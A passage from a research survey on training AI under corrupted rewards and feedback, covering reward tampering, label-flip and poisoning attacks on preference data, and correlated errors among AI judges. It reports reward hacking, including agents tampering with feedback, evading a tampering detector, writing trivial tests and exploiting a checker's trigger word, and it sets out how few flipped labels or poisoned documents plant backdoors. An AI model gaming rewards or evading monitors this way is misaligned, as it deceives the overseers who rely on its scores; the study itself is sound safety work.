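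Under the theorem, the agent can use trusted data for some states and majority rule for the rest. But the majority has to hold for each reward separately. If 10 of 1,000 states may be corrupt, 99% of the states are honest, yet when the agent can observe a reward from only 20 states, all 10 corrupt states may be among them, and the vote may be tied.

Under these conditions, the agent that reasons about corruption also succeeds, and its average regret falls towards zero. However, the proof does not show that it learns quickly. The proof uses an agent that moves at random, which gives an upper bound on the expected learning time of about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps in an environment with 25 states, five actions and up to eight steps between states.

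Decoupling helps only if errors depend on where the agent is. Someone who wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful will say so wherever the robot asks, and a majority vote will confirm the mistake. Robots that learn by watching people have a related problem, because they mostly see what people do nearby. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, all the evidence about a person's preferences comes from a state where the robot misperceives the person's actions, so the robot stays in the state the person likes less.

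### Testing decoupled feedback

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested a version in which the feedback is how much a supervisor approves of an action, given its long-term consequences. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks for approval of the other. It learns only from the answer.

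Suppose working deserves an approval score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken sees 10 for tampering and 1 for working, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent asks about an action chosen separately from the one it takes. If it has just tampered, working scores 11 and tampering scores 10. If it hasn't, working scores 1 and tampering scores 0. Working scores 1 higher in both cases.

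In the main experiment, agents moved around a simulated 3D room collecting apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, and the agents could push the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Learns from approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
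| Learns from approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback that the blocks don't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that learns from the approval of one action at a time has no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper, but it still tampered when it came across the blocks. Asking for approval of an action separate from the one the agent took reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it.

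The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues' proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent asks about. If it raised the score only when the agent asked about tampering, the method would fail. In the experiment, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is a better-informed supervisor than most people would be.

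*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies approval to language models. The method trains a model on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. This judgement must not depend on what the step actually led to. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, the model scored lower on the training reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

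MONA removes the reward for schemes that take several steps, but a model can still win approval with a single bad answer, for example by telling users what they want to hear. A model trained with MONA also cannot learn strategies that are good for reasons the overseer doesn't understand.

### Choosing at random among good options

Some agents have no second source of information about their rewards. In the example of 100 rooms, the agent failed because it settled on one predictable room, and that room could be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues therefore adapt Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilization, in which the agent chooses at random among good options instead of taking the best one.

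With two corrupt rooms, their formula sets a reward threshold of 0.86. The agent picks at random one of the 15 rooms that show at least that much and stays there. At most two of the 15 are corrupt, so it has at least an 87% chance of choosing an honest room. Its true reward therefore averages at least 0.74 per step, while an agent that always settles in the same room may get only 0.01.

A higher threshold leaves only better uncorrupted rooms on the list, but it also shortens the list, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt room. With n rooms, of which at most q are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/n), which guarantees an average reward of (1 − √(q/n))². If one room in 1,000 is corrupt, the guaranteed average is about 0.94.

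Some guarantee remains even when most of the top-scoring options are corrupt. If 10 of the 15 rooms were corrupt, the agent would still have a one in three chance of choosing an honest one. But the guarantee requires that good options are common and that the agent can visit every state and stay in the one it picks.

When the agent has to keep moving, it has to choose between policies instead of rooms. Many of the high-scoring policies could be different routes to the same corrupt state, so Everitt and colleagues' general version uses ones that earn their rewards in different states. Its guarantee is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, and the calculation is too large to be practical.

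The 2017 paper tested quantilization on a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1. The paper compared quantilization with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each state, and with a version of Q-learning that chose actions at random but favoured those with higher estimates.

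| Good tiles | Q-learning | Q-learning with random choices | Quantilization, at three thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

The numbers are average true rewards per step over 100 runs. Quantilization did far better in most cases, but individual runs varied widely. With one good tile, the simple rule should have averaged about 0.45 at all three thresholds, because only the good tile and the corrupt one were above them. The paper does not explain why the agent did worse.

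Quantilization cannot help an agent that has not found the good options. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of a simple boat race without telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over a single arrow to collect its reward repeatedly. It earned about 9 in observed reward and 13 on a hidden score that measured real progress. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24 in observed reward and 48 on the hidden score, so moving back and forth was a worse strategy even for collecting observed reward. When they trained smaller models on tasks of this kind, the models settled on the first strategy that earned reward and never discovered the safe one.

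Choosing the highest-scoring option is also a problem when a reward model picks the best of a language model's many answers, because the reward model may mistakenly give an unusual answer a high score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers unlike those the language model typically gives. This resembles quantilization, but it still picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

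### Rewards corrupted at random moments

Other work assumes that any state may sometimes give a false reward, rather than a few states always doing so. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) let an adversary replace each observed reward with probability f, below one half. The agent takes each action in each state many times, so most of the rewards it sees for that action in that state are honest.

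If the honest rewards for an action never vary, their median is eventually exactly right, and the agent learns as well as it would without an adversary. If they vary, Maity and Mitra use a trimmed mean. The method uses half of the rewards to decide which values count as extreme, then averages the other half with the extremes cut off. This average can still occasionally be far off, so the agent ignores any result that is implausibly large. The earlier *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) studied a simpler version of Q-learning that updates every action in every state at once.

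When honest rewards vary, the agent cannot tell rare but genuine high rewards from false ones, so some error always remains, as it does when estimating any average from corrupted data. This error is of order σ√f, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest rewards.

This error grows when the agent adds up future rewards. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the total can be ten times a single reward, so an error of 0.1 in every reward becomes an error of 1 in the total. Maity and Mitra prove that no method can avoid an error of this order.

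The limit on their own method's error is higher if the agent rarely tries some actions. If the rarest combination of state and action makes up 1% of the data, the part of the limit due to corruption is multiplied by 100. Their follow-up, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), removes this factor when only the rewards are corrupt. Its method collects data in batches and updates the agent's estimates once per batch. The follow-up also covers adversaries that falsify which state the agent reaches next. Both papers allow any f below one half, but the follow-up's conditions on the trimmed mean imply that f can be at most about 8%.

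Neither method would help the robot in the shower. All of its readings there are false, so their median is false too.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The same difference matters when developers train language models with automatic checkers, such as tests that run a program. A checker may accept some wrong answers (false positives) and reject some right ones (false negatives). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study errors that occur at random, and show that the direction of learning depends on

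J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

A checker's J is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 50% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.2, and the model still learns because right answers earn rewards more often. At J = 0, both earn rewards equally often and the model learns nothing. Below 0, it learns to give wrong answers. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

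In their mathematical model, random errors with J above 0 slow learning but do not lower the accuracy the learner eventually reaches. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that errors do more harm in real training when it has a fixed length or has to keep the model close to its starting point. Language models also differ widely in how well they tolerate errors. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with reversed rewards on 30%.

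An error that the model can trigger at will does much more damage, even if it is rare at first. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. When a different trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

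Trusted feedback helped, but the model needed a lot of it. When false rewards had only stopped the model from improving, using a correct checker on every tenth training step let it keep improving, though more slowly. Preventing a collapse took a correct checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

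## Training a language model on partly corrupted preference labels

Developers collect preference labels to teach a language model things that no automatic test can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is justified. For each label, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. AI systems can also do this job, but the annotators in this section are people.

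### From labels to a reward model

Most developers convert the labels into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

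A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number. Training adjusts it until the formula fits the labels as closely as possible. The main language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same formula to train the language model on the labels without a separate reward model.

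### Random flips and targeted flips

Suppose 80% of honest annotators prefer A to B, and a random process then flips each label with probability p. A's expected share of the votes is

0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.5 + 0.3(1 − 2p).

The flips multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2p, the same factor as for randomly mislabelled examples.

| Labels flipped | Votes for A | Reward gap that fits the votes |
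|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 |

When the flip rate p is below one half, the better answer still gets the higher reward, and a developer who knows p can correct for the weaker signal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected effect of the flips and divides the result by 1 − 2p, which is zero when p is 50%. If p is 40%, the corrected loss is three times the loss for the label as given minus twice the loss for the reversed label, so chance variation in the labels has a much larger effect.

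An adversary who chooses which labels to flip needs to flip far fewer. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 labels compare an accurate answer with a misleading one about the safety of one medicine, and honest annotators prefer the accurate answer in 1,600 of them. If the adversary flips 601 of those, 1,001 labels favour the misleading answer and 999 favour the accurate one. The reward model then scores misleading answers about this medicine higher, although 99.4% of all labels are honest.

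In general, if a topic makes up a share s of the labels and honest annotators prefer the right answer with probability q, the adversary has to flip just over s(q − ½) of all labels. The correction for random flips doesn't help, because it assumes the same error rate on every topic. The calculation assumes that the reward model learns about the medicine only from those 2,000 labels. If it also learns from other topics that accurate answers are better, the adversary may need more flips.

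### How many flips a learner can absorb

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that chooses which answers to compare. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a prompt, picks two answers and sees one preference label. An adversary sees the answers and the honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels in total. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as its length and politeness, and the learner has to find the weights.

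Leaving out logarithms, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

d√T/κ + dC/κ,

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The first term is the cost of learning from honest labels, and the second is the cost of the flips. κ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward gaps into probabilities. When κ is small, even a large difference in reward may barely change the labels.

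To see why d multiplies the damage, suppose a model can answer in 100 styles, each with its own feature, and one style is better than the rest. Honest annotators prefer that style to a standard answer 60% of the time and split evenly on the other 99. The adversary can make the better style look no better than the others by flipping 10 of every 100 labels that involve it, so 1,000 flips can hide it for 10,000 comparisons. The adversary could be hiding any of the 100 styles, so the learner has to test each one about 10,000 times, or a million comparisons in total. The 1,000 flips are only 0.1% of those labels. With 10 styles, the learner would need 100,000 comparisons, and the same 1,000 flips would be 1% of the labels.

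If the adversary can flip a fixed share f of all labels, C = fT and the second term becomes (df/κ)T. The bound then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it no longer guarantees that average regret falls towards zero.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, extend this analysis to agents that must avoid rare disasters. They judge an agent by its average reward over the worst share w of its runs, such as the worst 10%. Their bound is of order

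(d/κ)√(T/w) + dC/(κw).

When w is 1, the average covers all runs and the bound has the same form as Di and colleagues'. When w is 0.1, the first term is about three times as large and the second is ten times as large, because false labels can distort exactly the runs in the worst tenth.

Regret in this setting can never exceed 2BT, where B is the largest possible difference in reward between any run and a fixed reference run. The bound is therefore informative only if the flips' term is smaller than that, which requires f to be below 2Bκw/d. With the Bradley–Terry formula and B = 1, κ is about 0.2. Setting the other constants to 1 and ignoring the first term gives these limits:

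| Reward features (d) | Largest share of flips, judging by all runs | Largest share of flips, judging by the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.004% |

The limit must shrink as features are added, whatever the algorithm, because Di and colleagues' lower bound is already proportional to T when the adversary flips one label in d. But that bound describes the worst combination of task and adversary, so a learner facing less harmful errors may tolerate far more of them. Both papers also assume the features are known in advance, whereas a neural reward model learns its own.

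Flipping labels does the most damage where honest annotators nearly all agree. Suppose two answers differ in reward by 4, so that 982 of 1,000 honest labels favour the better one. Flipping 18 of those 982 lowers the estimated gap from 4 to 3.3. If the annotators had been evenly split, 18 flips would have moved the estimate by only 0.07.

Di and colleagues' algorithm limits the effect of each flip by giving less weight to comparisons with unfamiliar features. A false label about a rare kind of answer cannot move the estimate far, but honest labels about rare answers lose weight too. The algorithm also needs a limit on the number of flips set in advance, and it has no useful guarantee if there are more. Over T rounds, setting the limit at about √T barely weakens the guarantee. For a million rounds, that is 1,000 flips, or 0.1%.

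Ni and Lai tested the same kind of weighting on a small simulated task with 6,000 comparisons and 20 flips. The weighting roughly halved regret, from about 5,400 to 2,650, compared with a method that allowed for flips but weighted all comparisons equally. A third method did not allow for flips and sometimes had lower regret than either, but its uncertainty estimates became unreliable. In the simpler version of the task, with 80 flips, its confidence range missed the true weights at some point in each of the ten runs.

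### Many slightly biased sources

A company may collect labels from several groups of annotators, each slightly biased but not malicious. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) assume that M sources label every comparison. Each source's probability of preferring an answer can differ from the ideal probability, but these differences add up to at most ω over T comparisons. Their algorithm's regret is of order √(T/M) + ω, and no algorithm can improve on that order.

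Suppose each source is off by one percentage point on each of 10,000 comparisons, so ω is 100. With constants set to 1, the bound is 200 for one source and 110 for 100 sources. More sources cannot bring it below 100, because they may all err in the same direction. A learner that pools the labels as if they were unbiased can have regret of order ω√T, which here is 10,000, or 1 per comparison.

The guarantee is of little use against a source that always lies, because its ω grows in proportion to T.

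A developer who works with an existing dataset cannot choose what to compare. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary who can rewrite both the answers and the labels in a fraction f of the records, where f is less than one half. If the honest records cover every feature well, the error is roughly proportional to f. If they cover only the best behaviour and some alternatives to it, the method's error is proportional to √f. With 1% of the records corrupted and constants set to 1, these errors are 0.01 and 0.1. The paper is about several agents learning together, but earlier work found the same dependence on f for a single agent.

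More features also make this harder. The first bound divides the error by a measure of how well the data cover the least common feature. With d features of limited total size, that measure is at most 1/d, so the bound grows at least in proportion to d.

### What flipped labels did to two reward models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's preferences between AI answers, after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The gap between a model's scores for the two answers in a pair halved at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and at 32.6% for Gemma (2 billion). Under the 1 − 2p formula, which describes the lead in votes, it would halve at 25%.

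The standard measure of a reward model is its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Accuracy barely reflected the damage, falling by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. Halving the gap between two answers' scores does not change accuracy, because the same answer still scores higher.

Besides shrinking the gaps between scores, the swaps changed which answer the reward model preferred, in 11% of pairs when 10% of the labels were swapped and in 44% when half were. If they had only shrunk every gap by the same factor, a developer could have compensated by weakening the penalty for drifting from the original language model. The reward models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. Even when the labels were pure noise, longer answers tended to get higher scores.

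Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half the labels swapped chose answers that were no better than random ones. But its own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

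Wu tested targeted swaps of 30% of the labels. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest gaps did limited harm. Swapping them on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal and changed DeBERTa's preferred answer in 40% of pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Wu suggests that a reward model gets much of what it learns from pairs with small gaps.

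In contrast, *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in ranked lists of answers, swapping two nearly tied answers often left most of the order intact, while moving a poor answer to the top did more harm. One swap leaves many of a list's comparisons correct but reverses the only comparison in a pair. The labels an adversary should target therefore seem to depend on how the developer collects labels and trains on them.

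In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) trained robots to handle objects and got strong performance even with 30% of the preference labels corrupted. Many labels can also be wrong without an adversary. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

### Why the number of false examples may matter more than their share

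Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a larger dataset does not always protect a model, even though an adversary has to corrupt more examples to reach the same share. They studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger phrase appears. In their main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

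They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. When they fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

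A likely explanation is that the clean examples provide no evidence about the trigger. In the medicine example, the adversary had to outvote 1,600 honest labels. But if the topic is a phrase that no honest contributor uses, false examples make up 100% of the evidence on it. What matters is the share of false examples among those relevant to the same question.

Regret bounds do not capture this danger well, because a model can have low average regret across all prompts and still fail every time the trigger appears. In Di and colleagues' bound, a fixed number of flips adds a fixed amount to total regret, so their effect on average regret shrinks as T grows.

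Souly and colleagues poisoned documents and example answers, not preference labels, and tested only simple behaviours. An annotator who can only flip labels on other people's prompts cannot introduce a new phrase, though one who also writes prompts might. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors. The researchers did not test whether backdoors created during the first stage of training survive the safety training that usually precedes release.

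### Checking labels and keeping records

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate each annotator's reliability along with the rewards, so they don't need golden questions. They multiply the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, r_A − r_B, by a reliability β, which is 1 for an ideal annotator, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for an adversary. In their experiments the method stayed accurate with many careless annotators and some adversarial ones.

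But reversing the sign of every β and every reward leaves the formula unchanged, as with the trust values of Hosseini and colleagues. A few labels from an expert are enough to tell which version is right, which makes this semi-verified learning with only two candidates. If the right rewards agree with the expert on 80% of pairs, and the reversed ones therefore on 20%, nine expert labels identify the right version 98% of the time.

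These nine labels would not reveal flips confined to one topic. If 2% of labels concern the medicine, the expert has to check about 450 random labels to find nine about it. The expert can check fewer by deliberately sampling sensitive topics, but cannot search for a trigger phrase that only the adversary knows.

An annotator's record has a similar weakness, because someone who lies only about the medicine may still be right on 98% of labels, more than many honest annotators. Ghasemi and Crowley's audits keep a separate record for each kind of situation, but that helps only if the developer has classed questions about the medicine as their own kind.

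Developers can't rely on annotators to catch tampering with their own labels either. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The participants didn't notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after a swap, praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

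Another approach is to look for labels that don't fit the others. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains once on all the labels, then uses the result to decide how much each label should count in a second round. The first round has to be roughly right, so most comparisons must be reliable. If the adversary supplied most of the labels on the medicine, the second round may discard the honest ones.

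Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, analyse a simplified version of DPO in which the effect of a flipped label on each training step depends only on how much the two answers' features differ. The developer can therefore work out in advance which flips would do the most harm. If up to 100 labels may be false, their method removes the 100 most influential pairs, without trying to identify which labels are false.

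Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs have an influence of 1 and the rest have 0.2. Without the defence, 100 flips can shift the average training step by up to 0.01. Removing the 100 influential pairs reduces that limit to 0.002, but the removal can itself shift the step by up to 0.012, because the model also learns the most from influential pairs when they are honest. In general, the limit on the total error from flips and removal is never lower than the worst an adversary could do without the defence. Removing the pairs helps only if the model can learn much the same thing from the rest. In the paper's experiments, the defence helped most when the flips were concentrated on the influential pairs.

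### Removing the gain from lying

Some annotators may lie to make the model suit their own tastes. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by lying, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategyproof.

Suppose five annotators care about the length of answers. Four prefer short answers, with weights of −1, −1, −2 and −2, and the fifth prefers long ones, with a weight of +1. The average is −1, so the model writes short answers. If the fifth annotator labels as if their weight were +7, the average becomes +0.2 and the model writes long ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

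A classic voting theorem implies that a method that is always strategyproof must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options. With k annotators, either rule can provide as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or 1% if there are 100 annotators.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore use the median and accept that annotators can still gain a little by lying. They estimate each annotator's weights separately and take the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. In the example, the median is −1 whether the fifth annotator reports +1 or +7. This works if the model can adjust each feature independently, so that making answers shorter does not also make them less polite.

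The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. With weights of −1, −1, −1, +5 and +5, long answers would satisfy the group more in total, but the median is −1. The paper's bound on this loss shrinks as the number of annotators grows, provided that each supplies enough labels. With constants set to 1, the error from estimating the weights is as small as the loss from using the median only when each of k annotators labels k³ comparisons, which is a million each for 100 annotators.

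Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that the developer already has everyone's stated preferences. They show that two other rules are strategyproof. The first holds a separate vote on each question the model will face, counting the direction of each preference but not its strength. The second picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, so lying affects the outcome only if the liar is picked, and then it makes the outcome worse for them.

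All these rules are designed for people who act alone and want a better result for themselves. They do not deter an adversary who wants to harm the model or who controls many accounts. The median still needs an honest majority, and under the random rule an adversary with 30% of the accounts has a 30% chance of deciding the whole result.

### Disagreement that is not dishonest

A reputation score can make honest disagreement look like lying. Suppose 70 of 100 honest annotators prefer blunt answers and the other 30 prefer gentle ones. An annotator who prefers blunt answers agrees with another randomly chosen annotator about 70% of the time, while one who prefers gentle answers does so only about 30% of the time.

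If most of the comparisons were like this, Shejole and colleagues' method could give the smaller group negative reliability. It would then count that group's votes for gentle answers as evidence against gentle answers, and a 70–30 split would look almost unanimous. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead lowers the weight of comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree. This avoids counting anyone's vote in reverse, but the model then learns least from the questions on which people disagree.

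The developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether the 30 annotators are lying or have different tastes. An expert can settle a question of fact, such as whether a medicine is safe. If the question is one of taste, the developer has to decide whose preferences should count, because an expert would only add one more opinion.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest checking whether annotators' answers are consistent with their own earlier answers instead of with the majority's. People often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording or order of the options. Repeating or rewording a question can reveal this. A person with a rare but firm preference passes this test, unlike someone who clicks at random.

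Using two existing datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators added more than random noise. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority judgment of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A developer's choice of which annotators to remove can therefore change what the model learns to treat as harmful.

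Consistent labels may not mean what the developer thinks they mean. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" can pass every consistency test while judging a different quality from everyone else, and so can an adversary who lies the same way each time.

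## Using a panel of AI evaluators that may fail together

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so many developers use an AI model as a judge that scores an answer or picks the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made an early case for AI judges as a cheaper substitute for human ratings of open-ended answers, which a simple program cannot grade. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers also use the verdicts to train models and filter training data. Another reason to use AI judges is that people find models' mistakes harder to spot as the models improve.

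A single AI judge may favour long answers, or whichever answer comes first, and the model it helps to train learns the same quirks. On a panel, the other judges should outvote one judge's quirks. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, takes the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so one unusually strict model cannot settle a verdict alone. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 98% of the time, but AI judges do not err independently.

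### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Each judge scores 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on one it gets right. Let v be the variance of these scores, and let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0, one judge's errors don't help predict the other's, and if ρ is 1, both judges are wrong on exactly the same questions.

For n judges, the variance of the sum has n terms of v, one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of ρv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average:

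v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of m independent judges has a variance of v/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This m is the panel's effective number of judges. Nine judges with ρ = 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8, and 100 judges count as 1.98. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with ρ = 0.5 can't count as more than two judges, however large it is. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar limits for sources whose errors are related.

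The effective number describes how much the panel's average error varies. It does not determine how often the majority is right, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Suppose every judge is wrong on 20% of questions. In the last two rows of this table ρ is 0.5, so nine judges count as 1.8 in both:

| How the judges err | Majority of nine wrong | Majority of a huge panel wrong |
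|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2% | 0% |
| All wrong on one question in nine, and each wrong 10% of the time on the rest | 11% | 11% |
| Each wrong 60% of the time on a third of the questions, and never on the rest | 24% | 33% |

In the last row, the panel does worse than a single judge, and adding judges makes it worse still.

The theorem about picking good essays using ratings from a mostly dishonest crowd does not cover panels of AI evaluators that fail together. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that reliable raters err independently and, on average, rank items roughly as the manager would. Judges whose random errors fall on the same essays violate the first assumption, and judges who always overrate the same kind of essay violate the second. These judges still agree with one another, so they could form the kind of large group the algorithm looks for.

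### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. One leaderboard had results for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies.

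These shared errors distort grading, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong cannot mark the correct answer as right.

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity as

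(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. They had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers.

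In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effect on a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. A panel with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

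Some correlation is unavoidable because some questions are harder than others. But Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to 5.8 independent evaluators on these pairs, compared with 2.2 for the nine models. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

A larger panel does not help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that on three tasks of this type, 32 judges still counted as about two. When they compared the spread of the panel's votes with the spread of human opinion, the 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people.

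Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes are more alike. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

| Panel | Judges | Average ρ | Effective number | Limit for any number of such judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
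| Li and colleagues: three tasks | 32 | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

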